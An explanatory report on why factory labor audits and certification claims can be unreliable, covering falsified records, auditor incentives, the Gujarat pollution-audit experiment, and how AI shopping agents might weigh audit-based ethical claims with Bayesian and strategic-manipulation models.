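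The factory has to sign off on the audit findings at a closing meeting, according to *New Report Exposes the Global Fashion Industry’s Broken Billion-Dollar Audit System* (2026), a press release from the British campaign group Labour Behind the Label. The auditors' report lists violations and often includes a plan for correcting them. The buyer gets a report or a rating, and the factory may get a certificate. Workers and shoppers rarely see the report, because it usually belongs to whoever paid for it.

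Ratings also vary between auditors. *Decent work in a globalized economy* (Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson, 2021) describes a supplier to about 70 brands whose final audit ratings had no relationship to the number of violations found. Two brands audited one factory in the same period, and one rated it "acceptable" while the other found "major deficiencies". Kuruvilla's *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* cites another factory whose score ranged from 5 to 87 out of 100 over thirteen assessments in three years. Conditions may have changed that much, or the assessments may have differed. Either way, a seller who could choose which score to publish could make the factory look excellent.

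### How factories deceive auditors

A factory that fails an audit can lose its customers, so some managers hide violations, most often by falsifying records. A factory may keep a second set of books that shows shorter hours and higher wages than the real ones. Kishore Sharfudeen, who audited factories in southern India for the Italian firm RINA until 2010, told Type Investigations that some fire-safety training records named workers whom the attendance sheets marked absent that day. He said that "if you ask for the real records, you couldn't pass any factory," and he came to accept false books as long as they looked right.

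Managers also coach workers on what to tell auditors. Some workers lie without much pressure, because they expect that if the factory fails the audit, it will lose its orders and they will lose their jobs. A worker in Myanmar gives this reason in Broach's *Uncovering Audit Deception* (2022). Others need the overtime pay, so they deny working long hours.

Factories can also deceive or bribe auditors. Some send underage workers home or hide them in a dormitory or cellar. Others show the auditor a better factory than the one that makes the goods. Consultants in Guangdong, China, sell help with these tactics, and some guarantee a pass. Kuruvilla and colleagues report on an analysis of 15 of these consulting firms and eight years of one consultant's work logs. The services included a stand-in for the factory manager and software that generates false payroll records.

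Estimates of how common deception is are hard to compare, because they count different things. Transparentem cites these four:

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 203 auditors, 2018 | Auditors who had met workers who seemed coached | 40% |
| Fair Labor Association audits, 2010 | Suppliers that presented fake wage records | 40% |
| Survey of workers at 18 factories in Myanmar, 2016 | Workers whom someone had told to hide children during inspections | 20% |
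| Cornell University study of more than 40,000 audits | Audits that rested on falsified or unreliable information | 45% |

The first row counts every auditor who has met coached workers, even if only once in a long career, so the figure doesn't mean that managers coached workers before 40% of audits. The second row counts only the fakes that auditors noticed.

### What the Cornell study measured

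The largest of these studies comes from Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of industrial relations at Cornell, and his colleagues. They signed nondisclosure agreements to get data from inside the industry, including seven years of audits from one auditing firm. In a 2020 article in The Conversation, they reported that about 45% of 40,458 audits relied on falsified or unreliable information. In China and India, more than half of 31,652 audits did.

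China and India account for 78% of the sample, so an agent that applied the overall 45% rate of unreliable audits to a shirt from any country would be relying mostly on data from those two. If at least half of the audits in China and India were unreliable, the rate in the other countries was at most about 27%. The rate also varied by industry and was highest for toys, at 61%.

The researchers used the auditing firm's own process to decide which audits were unreliable. According to Kuruvilla and colleagues, the unreliable category covers both information that auditors clearly sensed was false and information they doubted was fully reliable. The study therefore counts auditors' suspicions, and nobody went back to the 40,458 sites to check the actual conditions.

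For this reason, 45% is not the share of factories that wrongly passed. An auditor who notices false wage records can fail the factory, and a factory with doubtful records may still treat its workers lawfully. An audit can also count as reliable because the deception worked. Suppose auditors mark 45 of 100 audits as unreliable. If they fail 30 of those factories and everything else they saw was true, at most 15 factories passed wrongly. If they pass all 45, and another 20 factories fooled them completely, as many as 65 could have passed wrongly. The published figures don't show which case is closer.

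In the study, unreliable audits recorded shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than reliable ones, as one would expect if factories falsify records to look better. An average over all audits therefore makes conditions look better than they are. Researchers can leave out the unreliable audits, as Bae (2021) did in a study of more than 20,000 reliable ones. But factories with honest records may differ from the rest in other ways, so the remaining audits may not represent the whole industry.

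### What workers told Transparentem

Workers can describe deception that auditors missed. Since 2016, Transparentem has interviewed hundreds of garment workers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar, away from their workplaces and without their employers' knowledge. Workers from nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills described how employers or recruiters hid violations.

At almost every site in India and Myanmar, workers said managers hid young colleagues or told them to stay away during audits. A 14-year-old at an Indian mill said managers locked her in a room until the auditors left. At four of five factories in Malaysia, Transparentem found signs that someone had concealed the fees migrants paid to get their jobs. Recruiters made some Bangladeshi workers say on video that they had paid nothing, and threatened to cancel the flights of those who refused. One of these workers had paid 140,000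 taka, about $1,650.

The factories in that case had asked for the videos as proof that nobody had charged the workers. A factory can therefore believe a false claim and pass it on, and an auditor who asks for evidence may get a video of a worker lying under threat.

These interviews show how factories deceive auditors but not how often, because the investigators did not ask every worker a standard set of questions about audits. The subject often came up unprompted, and many interviews did not cover it. Some workers had not seen what their colleagues described. Three manufacturing groups in India, a factory in Myanmar and a factory in Malaysia denied deceiving auditors.

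Buyers responded by ordering new audits, which found no workers under 18 at the factories in Myanmar. By then the factories may have stopped employing them or hidden them again. One company told Transparentem that part of a factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15 before its audit.

### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the clothing factory Ali Enterprises in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Many were on the top floor to collect their wages, behind barred windows and locked emergency exits. A few weeks earlier, RINA's auditors had found that the factory met the SA8000 standard.

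An audit can establish whether people could escape a fire, though it can't predict how one will start. The research agency Forensic Architecture reconstructed the factory fire and concluded that a working fire alarm alone would have greatly reduced the number of deaths. SAI's investigation found that the auditors had missed or ignored many obvious dangers and accepted evidently fake training records, according to Type Investigations. The factory had hundreds more workers than RINA had stated. Former workers later testified that the photographs in the audit report were at least six years old.

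Sharfudeen had warned SAI more than a year before the fire that RINA undercounted workers in India to shorten its inspections. SAI investigated his complaint and cleared RINA. After the fire, SAI suspended RINA from SA8000 audits, but only in Pakistan. RINA maintained that Ali Enterprises had complied with the standard on the day of the audit.

The case shows that auditors can miss even the hazards they are best placed to see. It can't establish how often they do, because locked exits in a certified factory attract no attention until there is a fire.

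### New evidence from Pakistan, Bangladesh and Thailand

Pakistani factories that export to large brands now undergo far more audits than they did in 2012. *Silenced* (Bryher and Kettell, 2026), a report for Labour Behind the Label, quotes a manager at a Lahore supplier who said auditors had been there on 220 of the previous 365 days. The report also covers a survey of 255 workers at eight factories that supply international brands. Labor advocates interviewed them outside the factories in the first half of 2025.

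Only 6% of the workers took home less than the minimum wage for unskilled work. But most garment jobs count as semi-skilled or skilled, and 44% earned less than the minimum for their own grade. When Bryher and Kettell accounted for overtime, the share rose to 65%.

One worker's pay shows why the hours matter. He pressed clothes for 40,000 rupees a month, which is above the minimum of 38,348 for his grade. He also worked 18 hours of overtime a week, or 78 a month, and the law requires employers to pay overtime at double the normal rate. With 208 normal hours in a month, his overtime was worth

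38,348 ÷ 208 × 2 × 78 = 28,761 rupees

He should therefore have earned 67,109. An auditor who saw his pay but not his overtime would have found nothing wrong. Some workers in the survey said they had to clock out at the end of a shift and then go back to work, so electronic time records can be wrong too.

Almost everyone who worked overtime got the double rate at two of the eight suppliers, but almost nobody did at the other six. If all eight have passed audits, an agent can't use the word "audited" to find the two that pay properly. Legal-aid staff chose the factories partly because they were nearby and accessible, so the results describe only these workers.

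In Labour Behind the Label's summary of *Silenced* (2026), an auditor explains that every finding needs "a documentary trail". If a worker reports unpaid overtime but the factory's records show payment, auditors leave out the worker's account, even if they believe it. A forged time sheet can therefore keep a true complaint out of the audit's findings.

FEMNET draws on interviews with 384 workers at 25 factories in Bangladesh that claimed several certificates or memberships. Of these workers, 89% said they regularly worked more than ten hours a day. In a larger survey of about 1,600 workers at 54 factories, 12% said they did not get the minimum wage, and 82% said they were not allowed to form unions. But 99% reported no child labor, and 96% said their factory met the legal requirements on maternity protection. Conditions had improved in some areas, but FEMNET could not clearly link the gains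 to certificates and thinks they more likely came from government measures, such as a higher minimum wage, or from a separate safety agreement.

Outsiders seldom get to compare audit files with what workers say, but court cases in a dispute over V.K. Garment, a factory in Thailand, made many of the documents public. In a June 2025 report, Canning accuses the audit firm Intertek of writing up one audit in three different ways to suit its client. The workers' case was still before the British courts when the report was published.

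### The industry's defense and what audits do detect

Audit organizations have responded to this criticism. SAI told Type Investigations that its certification is the best equipped to limit cheating and corruption in the industry. RINA defended its work at Ali Enterprises by saying that an audit describes one day. That is a fair description of any inspection, but it weakens the case of brands that use one audit to vouch for a whole season's production.

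Fair Wear, an organization whose member brands supposedly bought from 21 of the 25 factories in Bangladesh, objected that it had never assessed any of them. It also doesn't issue certificates or pass factories. Its inspectors interview workers both in the factory and off site, which FEMNET agrees makes its assessments far more thorough than ordinary audits. The Bangladeshi results are therefore evidence about common commercial audits and can't be used to judge Fair Wear's method.

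The organization behind the Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS) also checked FEMNET's findings against its own files. Its auditors had already recorded several of the same problems, but nobody had told the workers or the public. GOTS also found that several factories claimed to be GOTS-certified although they had never held a certificate or no longer held one.

Factory audits can record many violations and still miss the most serious abuse. Rappler reports on audits of three Malaysian sites owned by Brightway, whose customers include suppliers of protective equipment. The auditors described 61 violations of global ethical standards and ticked boxes for 50 violations of Malaysian labor law, yet each report's summary said the site used no forced labor. Nineteen months later, officials said they had found workers living in shipping containers there, and a government minister compared the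 conditions to modern slavery. Someone who read only the summaries would have missed both the recorded violations and the abuse that the auditors had not identified.

Large collections of audits also provide some information about working conditions. Toffel, Short and Ouellet analyzed 44,838 audits of 21,836 workplaces in 47 countries in *Codes in Context*. They found that factories followed labor standards more closely in countries that actively participate in the treaties of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labor agency. Random audit results would not show this pattern, though differences in how auditors work from one country to another may also contribute to it.

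The evidence on improvement shows the same divide between visible and hidden conditions. Kuruvilla concludes from earlier research that brands' codes and audits have brought limited and unstable gains in areas such as health and safety, and none in workers' freedom to organize and bargain. An auditor can document a new ventilation fan more easily than a worker's fear of joining a union.

### What an audit-based claim can tell an agent

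Little of this detail reaches shoppers. The Dutch fashion chain WE Fashion reported in 2024 that its factories were 100% compliant with its goal of "no forced labour". According to Vogt in *Audited ≠ Ethical*, Transparentem had found evidence of forced labor at one of the chain's suppliers in Mauritius a year earlier. WE Fashion said it doesn't rely only on audits, conceded that its claims "could have been clearer" and stopped using the supplier in July 2025. The Dutch consumer authority has agreed to investigate how to stop brands from using audits and certificates misleadingly.

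"Ethically made" is even broader than WE Fashion's claim. An agent should first find out what narrower claim the seller is making, because audits support some claims better than others.

| Claim | What a clean audit can support | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe building | Exits and alarms worked on the day of the visit | Managers lock the exits on other days |
| No child labor | Auditors saw no children, and the documents show adults | Children were hiding, or their documents are false |
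| Legal wages | Payroll records meet the legal minimum | The real working hours are longer |
| Living wage | Pay meets the figure that the auditor used | The figure is too low to live on |
| Freedom to organize | The factory has a policy or a workers' committee | Workers who join a union lose their jobs |

The SA8000 labor standard requires factories to pay a living wage within two years of certification, but it is vague about how to calculate one. Type Investigations obtained audit reports in which auditors set the living wage at $60 a month for one Indian factory and $80 for another. The legal minimum was $120, so both factories appeared to pay far more than a living wage. The Asia Floor Wage Alliance, a labor group, put the living wage at $390. A shirt from either factory could carry an audited "living wage" claim even though the worker who made it earned less than a third of the Alliance's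 figure.

The agent also needs to know which factory the auditors visited, when they went, which standard they applied and what they found. A certificate for a sewing factory doesn't cover the mill that spun the yarn or a workshop that secretly made part of the order. If the seller names neither the factory nor the standard, the agent has little evidence beyond the seller's word that the product was "ethically made".

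Bad audit results are easier to believe than good ones, because a factory has no reason to forge records that show 70-hour weeks. An agent that ranks shirts by audit score can reward forgery. Suppose two factories both work their staff 70 hours a week, but one shows the auditor its real time sheets and the other shows forged ones with 48 hours. The agent would choose the second factory's shirt.

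## What makes an auditor report the truth?

An auditor who finds violations has a break-even condition much like the seller's. Suppose an audit firm earns $500 a year from a factory that breaks the rules, and will keep the client for five more years if the factory passes. A false report is then worth $2,500 to the firm. If exposure would cost the firm a license worth $30,000, lying is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 8.3%. A reformer can raise that chance, or stop the factory from switching to a more lenient firm. Four economists tried both with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

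### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the results to the state pollution board. The board could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about $480 for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

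Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
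3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Such a back-check is a second, independent measurement that tests whether the auditor reported truthfully. The visits were unannounced and usually came within two weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

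To score accuracy, the researchers first calculated an error for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

The formula averaged the errors for water pollutants and for air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A perfect match scored zero, but an auditor who reported one pollutant too low and another too high could also score close to zero.

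At the plants under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The false readings were often just below the limit, where they would pass the plant without looking suspiciously low. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of back-checks fell in that range and 59% were over the limit.

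| Share of readings | Old rules | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The reform therefore cut false passes by about 80%. Assuming auditors never failed a clean plant, about a third of all passes were false under the old rules and about 8% under the reform.

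### Why the same auditors behaved differently

Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and found that those for plants under the reform were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit. So the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the new system. Extra income can't explain it either, since a firm could have spent the money on better work at all its plants.

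The firms faced different incentives at the two kinds of plant. Under the old rules, a reputation for leniency helped a firm win next year's contract. Under the reform, the plant could neither choose the auditor nor withhold the fee, so a lenient report earned the firm nothing and a back-check could expose it. An agent that trusted these firms by name would have given equal weight to their reports from both kinds of plant.

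Plants under the reform also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported accurately. The pollution board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

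More frequent inspections alone achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report by the same economists for the research funder 3ie, describes a second trial that raised government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

### Four changes tested as one

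The experiment can't show which of the reform's parts mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered. When the bonus began, reported pollution at those plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, though the researchers did not randomize the timing.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. With a higher fee alone, an auditor could take the money and keep inventing readings. With back-checks alone, plants would still seek out lenient auditors. With random assignment alone, the fee could still be too low to cover a proper audit.

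This matters for governments that copy only part of the package. Gujarat changed its rules in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, says the pollution board extended the tested reforms across the state. Its description of the new scheme includes software that assigns auditors at random and a fixed fee that plants pay, but doesn't mention back-checks or accuracy bonuses. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random selection and forbid financial ties between auditor and company. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave payment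 to later guidelines.

Pollution is also unusually easy to re-measure, because a second team can sample the same chimney ten days later. In a labor audit, a second inspector who reads the same forged time sheets will agree with the first, and a worker threatened by a manager may give both inspectors the same false answer. To recheck wages, an inspector would need a different source, such as bank records or interviews away from the factory, and coercion may leave no record.

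### Returning auditors, paying clients and team members

Evidence on labor audits comes mainly from the files of audit firms and retailers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large audit firm. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results.

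| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | −0.6 |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| All-female team, compared with an all-male team | +0.35 |
| Mixed team, compared with an all-male team | Nearly +0.5 |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | +0.14 |
| Unannounced visit | +0.2, not statistically significant |

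Returning auditors may look for the same problems as last time or grow friendly with the managers. In interviews, auditors said that female workers, who are the majority in many factories, speak more openly to women. The data can't confirm either explanation. No one back-checked these audits either, so a longer list of violations is only a rough sign that an audit was more truthful.

The effect of who pays for the audit looks small compared with the Gujarat results. This may be because buyers nearly always decided which factories the firm audited and who would pay, so suppliers had less opportunity to look for a lenient auditor.

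Auditors may also miss violations because they cut corners. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) includes a study, conducted with Short and Toffel, of 11,099 audits for one clothing and home goods retailer. The retailer chose the auditors and paid for every audit, so the factories had no fee to withhold. Yet outside auditors recorded 0.9 fewer new violations per audit than the retailer's own employees, compared with an average of 4.6 per audit. In a smaller set of closely matched audits, the gap was 2.2.

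Outside auditors recorded 0.8 more new violations in countries where the retailer's employees also did a good share of the audits and could easily check their work. Compared with a new lead auditor from the previous firm, a new firm recorded 1.1 more new violations and a returning lead auditor recorded 1.5 fewer. In this study, unannounced visits also made a clear difference, with auditors recording 0.5 more new violations.

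A label that advertises an "independent third-party audit" doesn't guarantee that the audit was thorough. In-house auditors have a different drawback for shoppers, because they report to the retailer, which decides what to publish.

Vague standards give auditors more room to be lenient. Carbon-offset projects sell credits for cutting emissions, and an auditor has to judge whether the cuts would have happened anyway. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) reports that bias is especially strong where auditors must make such judgments. A "living wage" claim has the same weakness if the auditor decides what wage qualifies.

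A paper by the legal scholars Coglianese and Giles examined 95 offset projects that overstated their benefits. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of the active auditors approved by the carbon registry Verra had validated at least one of them. Verra objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers picked those 95 out of 2,485 projects because they knew the credits were overstated. The objection is fair, since the 64% doesn't measure how often auditors are wrong. If the 95 projects were spread at random among auditors, an auditor with 30 projects would have about a 69% chance of having validated at least one. But the figure does show that the problem was not limited to a few rogue firms.

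### Monitoring by workers, backed by contracts

Workers see conditions every day, while an auditor sees them for a day or two. The Fair Food Program, which began on Florida tomato farms, relies on what workers know. The idea came from the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, which the Fair Food Program (2022) describes as a human rights organization founded by farmworkers. Large buyers such as Whole Foods and Walmart sign agreements to pay an extra penny a pound and to buy from farms that follow a code of conduct. Workers learn their rights under the code and can complain to a separate monitoring body, the Fair Food Standards Council. A farm that refuses to fix serious abuse can no longer sell to any participating buyer.

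This gives the farm a reason to settle complaints. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reports that the program has resolved thousands of them and helped protect hundreds of thousands of farmworkers. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Example in Action* says the program's complaint system is widely credited with ending sexual harassment and coercion in Florida's fields. It is hard to prove that these abuses have ended, because workers may also not complain out of fear.

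The pay figures are also hard to reconcile. The radio station WFDD cites a report by the Council that 30,000 tomato pickers earned an extra $15 million over four years, and calls this a 50 to 70% raise for each worker. But that is only $125 per picker per year, which would be a 50 to 70% raise only for someone who earned about $200 a year. The percentage may refer to the piece rate. If a picker gets 50 cents for a 32-pound bucket, an extra penny a pound adds 32 cents, or 64%, but only on tomatoes that participating companies buy.

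These results come largely from the program's own monitor, and the program covers only a tiny fraction of US farms. Growers' associations tried to stop it before the first farm joined, and one set up a rival safety scheme with fewer protections and no pay increase. The Labor Department has funded a $2.5 million project to try the model on flower farms in Chile, Mexico and South Africa. Results there would be a better test of whether it works elsewhere. Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2023) calls the evidence of success for social responsibility programs in general "thin, at best".

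The Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 workers. Many global retailers then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a legally binding agreement with unions. Under the agreement, according to Short and colleagues, the retailers would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on repairs at suppliers' factories. Engineers working for the Accord inspected about 1,600 factories and published the results. The companies had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to make them.

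Unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke the agreement. They brought two cases, and in 2018 one brand settled for $2.3 million. By 2019, factories had fixed about 90% of the problems found in the first inspections, according to the Accord's own count.

But most factories missed their original repair deadlines, and owners complained that they paid for repairs while brands kept pushing for low prices. The Accord also dealt mainly with fire, electrical and structural hazards, which engineers can reinspect. A shirt from a factory that completed its repairs probably came from a safer building, but the repairs are not evidence of how much the person who sewed it earned.

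Binding many buyers at once may matter because a single buyer often has little influence. Palmarozzo found that factories were more likely to fix violations when the buyer that audited them took a larger share of their output. If 12 brands with the same contract each buy 5% of a factory's shirts, together they account for 60%.

### What an agent needs to know about a verifier

Two shirts can both be "independently audited" under very different arrangements. To tell these arrangements apart, an agent needs four facts besides the verifier's name.

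| Fact about the verifier | Reason for doubt | Reason for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | The factory, which can switch to another firm | A regulator or a group of buyers, preferably at random |
| Who paid it? | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A common fund, at a fee fixed in advance |
| Does anyone re-check its work? | No, or only by rereading the factory's records | Yes, without warning and with separate evidence |
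| What does it lose by being wrong? | Little, like the firm that certified Ali Enterprises and lost only its SA8000 work in Pakistan | Its license or most of its future work |

The agent has to consider these facts together. If there is a 20% chance of a back-check and the audit firm from the opening example would always lose its $30,000 license for failing one, lying would lose it $6,000 on average, more than the $2,500 it would gain. If it would lose only a $350 bonus, the average loss would be $70, and lying would be profitable as long as the factory could choose its auditor.

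## How much weight should an agent give a claim?

An agent that knows who chose and paid a factory's auditor still has to decide how much more a shirt is worth because the factory passed the audit. If the agent can estimate how often good and bad factories pass, it can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. But sellers react to how much weight agents give a claim, so the claim can become less reliable once agents rely on it.

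### What a passed audit is worth

Suppose 30% of factories comply with a labor standard, and a lenient auditor passes 95% of those and 80% of the rest. Out of 1,000 factories, 285 comply and pass, while 560 pass without complying. A factory that passes therefore has a 285/845, or 34%, chance of complying. If the auditor passed only 20% of the noncompliant factories, that chance would be 285/425, or 67%.

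The same calculation is shorter with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. It is 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, for the lenient auditor and 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, for the strict one. A sentence that every seller would write, honest or not, has a ratio of 1, so it should not change the agent's estimate of whether the claim is true.

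If the user would pay $5 extra for certainty of compliance, the lenient auditor's pass adds about $0.19 to the value of the shirt and the strict auditor's adds $1.85. Actual agents can far exceed these figures. In the price-equivalent audit, the strongest best-seller sentence was worth 21.4% of the price to GPT-4o. An agent that reacted as strongly to "audited factory" would pay $8.56 extra for a $40 shirt, which is more than the $5 the user would pay for certainty.

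A failed audit can be much more informative than a pass. If the lenient auditor fails a factory, the probability of compliance drops from 30% to 10%, which lowers the shirt's value by $1.02.

The pollution audits in Gujarat allow a rough estimate of real likelihood ratios. Auditors passed 66% of over-limit readings under the old rules and 13% under the reform. Assuming they never failed a clean plant, the likelihood ratios for a pass were about 1.5 and 7.6, respectively. Nobody has published comparable figures for labor audits, and the Cornell study counted unreliable audits rather than false passes, so an agent can use a range instead. If it thinks an auditor passes between 50% and 80% of bad factories, a pass raises the probability of compliance to between 34% and 45% and is worth $0.19 to $0.74.

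### Do language models weigh evidence this way?

Language models often depart from Bayes' rule. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured how outside suggestions changed the answers of 12 models. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, but on arithmetic problems the models first pulled the prior odds toward even by raising them to a power between 0.20 and 0.65. A shopping agent that used a power of 0.4 would treat the 30% base rate as 42%, and the lenient auditor's pass would then raise its estimate to 46%, instead of the 34% that Bayes' rule gives.

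When asked to solve a set of logic problems, the models also adopted 93 to 100% of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them. A shopping agent could likewise judge a claim to be unsupported and still buy the shirt because of it.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources with different track records. When asked, Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two track records had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol always identified the more reliable source and always changed its choice when the track records were swapped, but it barely reacted to whether reports were independent of each other. GPT-5.4 reacted strongly to independence and little to track records.

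A written rule in the prompt can help. When the researchers added a principle for weighing sources, two Qwen models became 39 and 47 percentage points more sensitive to track records. A developer could also have the model estimate how often good and bad factories pass, then do the multiplication in ordinary code.

### How the weight changes the evidence

The likelihood ratio of a claim depends on how much agents reward it. In the earlier example of 100 shirt sellers, the living-wage claim had a ratio of 8 (0.80/0.10) before agents rewarded it and 1.7 (1.00/0.60) afterward.

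Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out what a decision-maker should do about this. In a simple version of their model, a seller reports

x = θ + wγ

where θ is the product's true quality, γ is the seller's skill at gaming and w is the weight that the agent gives the report. Quality and skill vary independently between sellers, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the agent ignores reports (w = 0), nobody bothers to inflate them. The more weight it gives them, the more sellers inflate.

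The agent estimates quality as wx. Its error is w²γ − (1 − w)θ, so the expected squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the loss from giving the report too little weight, and the second is the loss from gaming. The second grows quickly because a higher weight both encourages sellers to game the report and makes the estimate more sensitive to that gaming.

| Weight w | Error from underusing the report | Error from gaming | Total |
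|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the report) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 1 (face value) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A developer who studied reports from before agents used them would find them perfectly accurate and choose a weight of 1. Sellers would then game their reports until the agent's estimates were no better than if it ignored them. Refitting to the new data would give a weight of 1/(1 + w²), where w is the previous weight, or 0.5. Sellers would then game less, and the next refit would give 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73. The weight eventually settles at 0.68, which is the best weight for the reports that sellers make in response to it.

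The agent can do better with a weight of 0.59. Because 0.68 is the best weight for the existing reports, lowering it slightly barely hurts the agent's performance at first, but it makes sellers game their reports less. Once the reports become more honest, 0.74 would fit them best. The developer has to commit to the lower weight anyway, because routine retraining on the new reports would raise it and undo the gain.

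Committing to a lower weight helps an agent only if sellers respond to that agent in particular. Suppose one small agent uses 0.59 while sellers keep gaming their claims for a market that uses 0.68. Its error is then 0.33, slightly higher than if it had also used 0.68. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competing decision-makers to end up at the self-consistent weight. Meta's Muse accounted for about half of the agent orders that Forter tracked, so it might have enough influence to do better, although sellers also write for human shoppers.

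The best weight also depends on how much sellers differ in their skill at gaming a claim. If they all inflated their reports by 10 points, the agent could subtract 10 to get the true values. In this model, the best weight rises to 0.77 if gaming skill varies half as much between sellers, and falls to 0.42 if it varies twice as much. Claims that are hard to inflate leave less room for these differences, so an agent should give more weight to a phone's disassembly mark, which anyone can check against a teardown, than to a factory's statement about wages.

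The model leaves out two things that can justify a higher weight. In the model, sellers respond only by gaming, but some may raise wages instead, and a user may want to encourage that even if the agent's estimates become less accurate. Gaming is also unrelated to quality in the model. If the worst factories inflate the most, their reports move closer to those of the best, and the agent may need to magnify the remaining differences. Frankel and Kartik show that the best weight can then exceed 1, provided gaming is limited.

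### Combining several claims

A shirt's listing may mention an audit, a wage policy and recycled fiber. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the model to several features, which an intermediary combines into one score for a buyer.

In one example, two features are equally informative about quality, but sellers' ability to distort the second varies twice as much as their ability to distort the first. Without distortion, each would get a weight of 0.33. A buyer who sees both and estimates quality from them as well as possible uses weights of 0.34 and 0.28. The best score in Ball's model uses 0.35 and 0.27, shifting weight further toward the feature that is harder to game.

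The intermediary gets a better result by showing the buyer only the total. A buyer who saw the separate features would want to raise the weight on the second one, because its low weight had led sellers to distort it less. Sellers would anticipate this. If the buyer can commit to fixed weights, it doesn't need the intermediary. The best weights are then 0.33 and 0.26, and sellers spend less on distortion.

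For AI shopping, this suggests that a separate service could score a product's ethics and give the shopping agent only the total. This would help if the service had enough users for sellers to care about its weights. A small agent that manufacturers don't notice is still better off seeing all six marks of a phone's repairability index than the index alone.

### Labels that share a source

A brand calls a shirt "ethically made", the retailer adds a "responsible choice" badge, and the marketplace lists the shirt under "conscious fashion". If all three labels rely on one audit, an agent that multiplies a likelihood ratio for each label counts the audit three times.

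*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much weight three agreeing reports deserve if each is right 65% of the time. The weight depends on the correlation between the reports' errors. The last column applies the paper's weights to a factory with a 30% chance of complying.

| Correlation | Three reports count as | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
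| 0 (independent) | 3.00 reports | 73% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 49% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 44% |

Adding more labels doesn't solve the problem if their errors are correlated. When the errors are normally distributed with pairwise correlation ρ, k labels carry as much information as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand labels carry less information than two independent labels.

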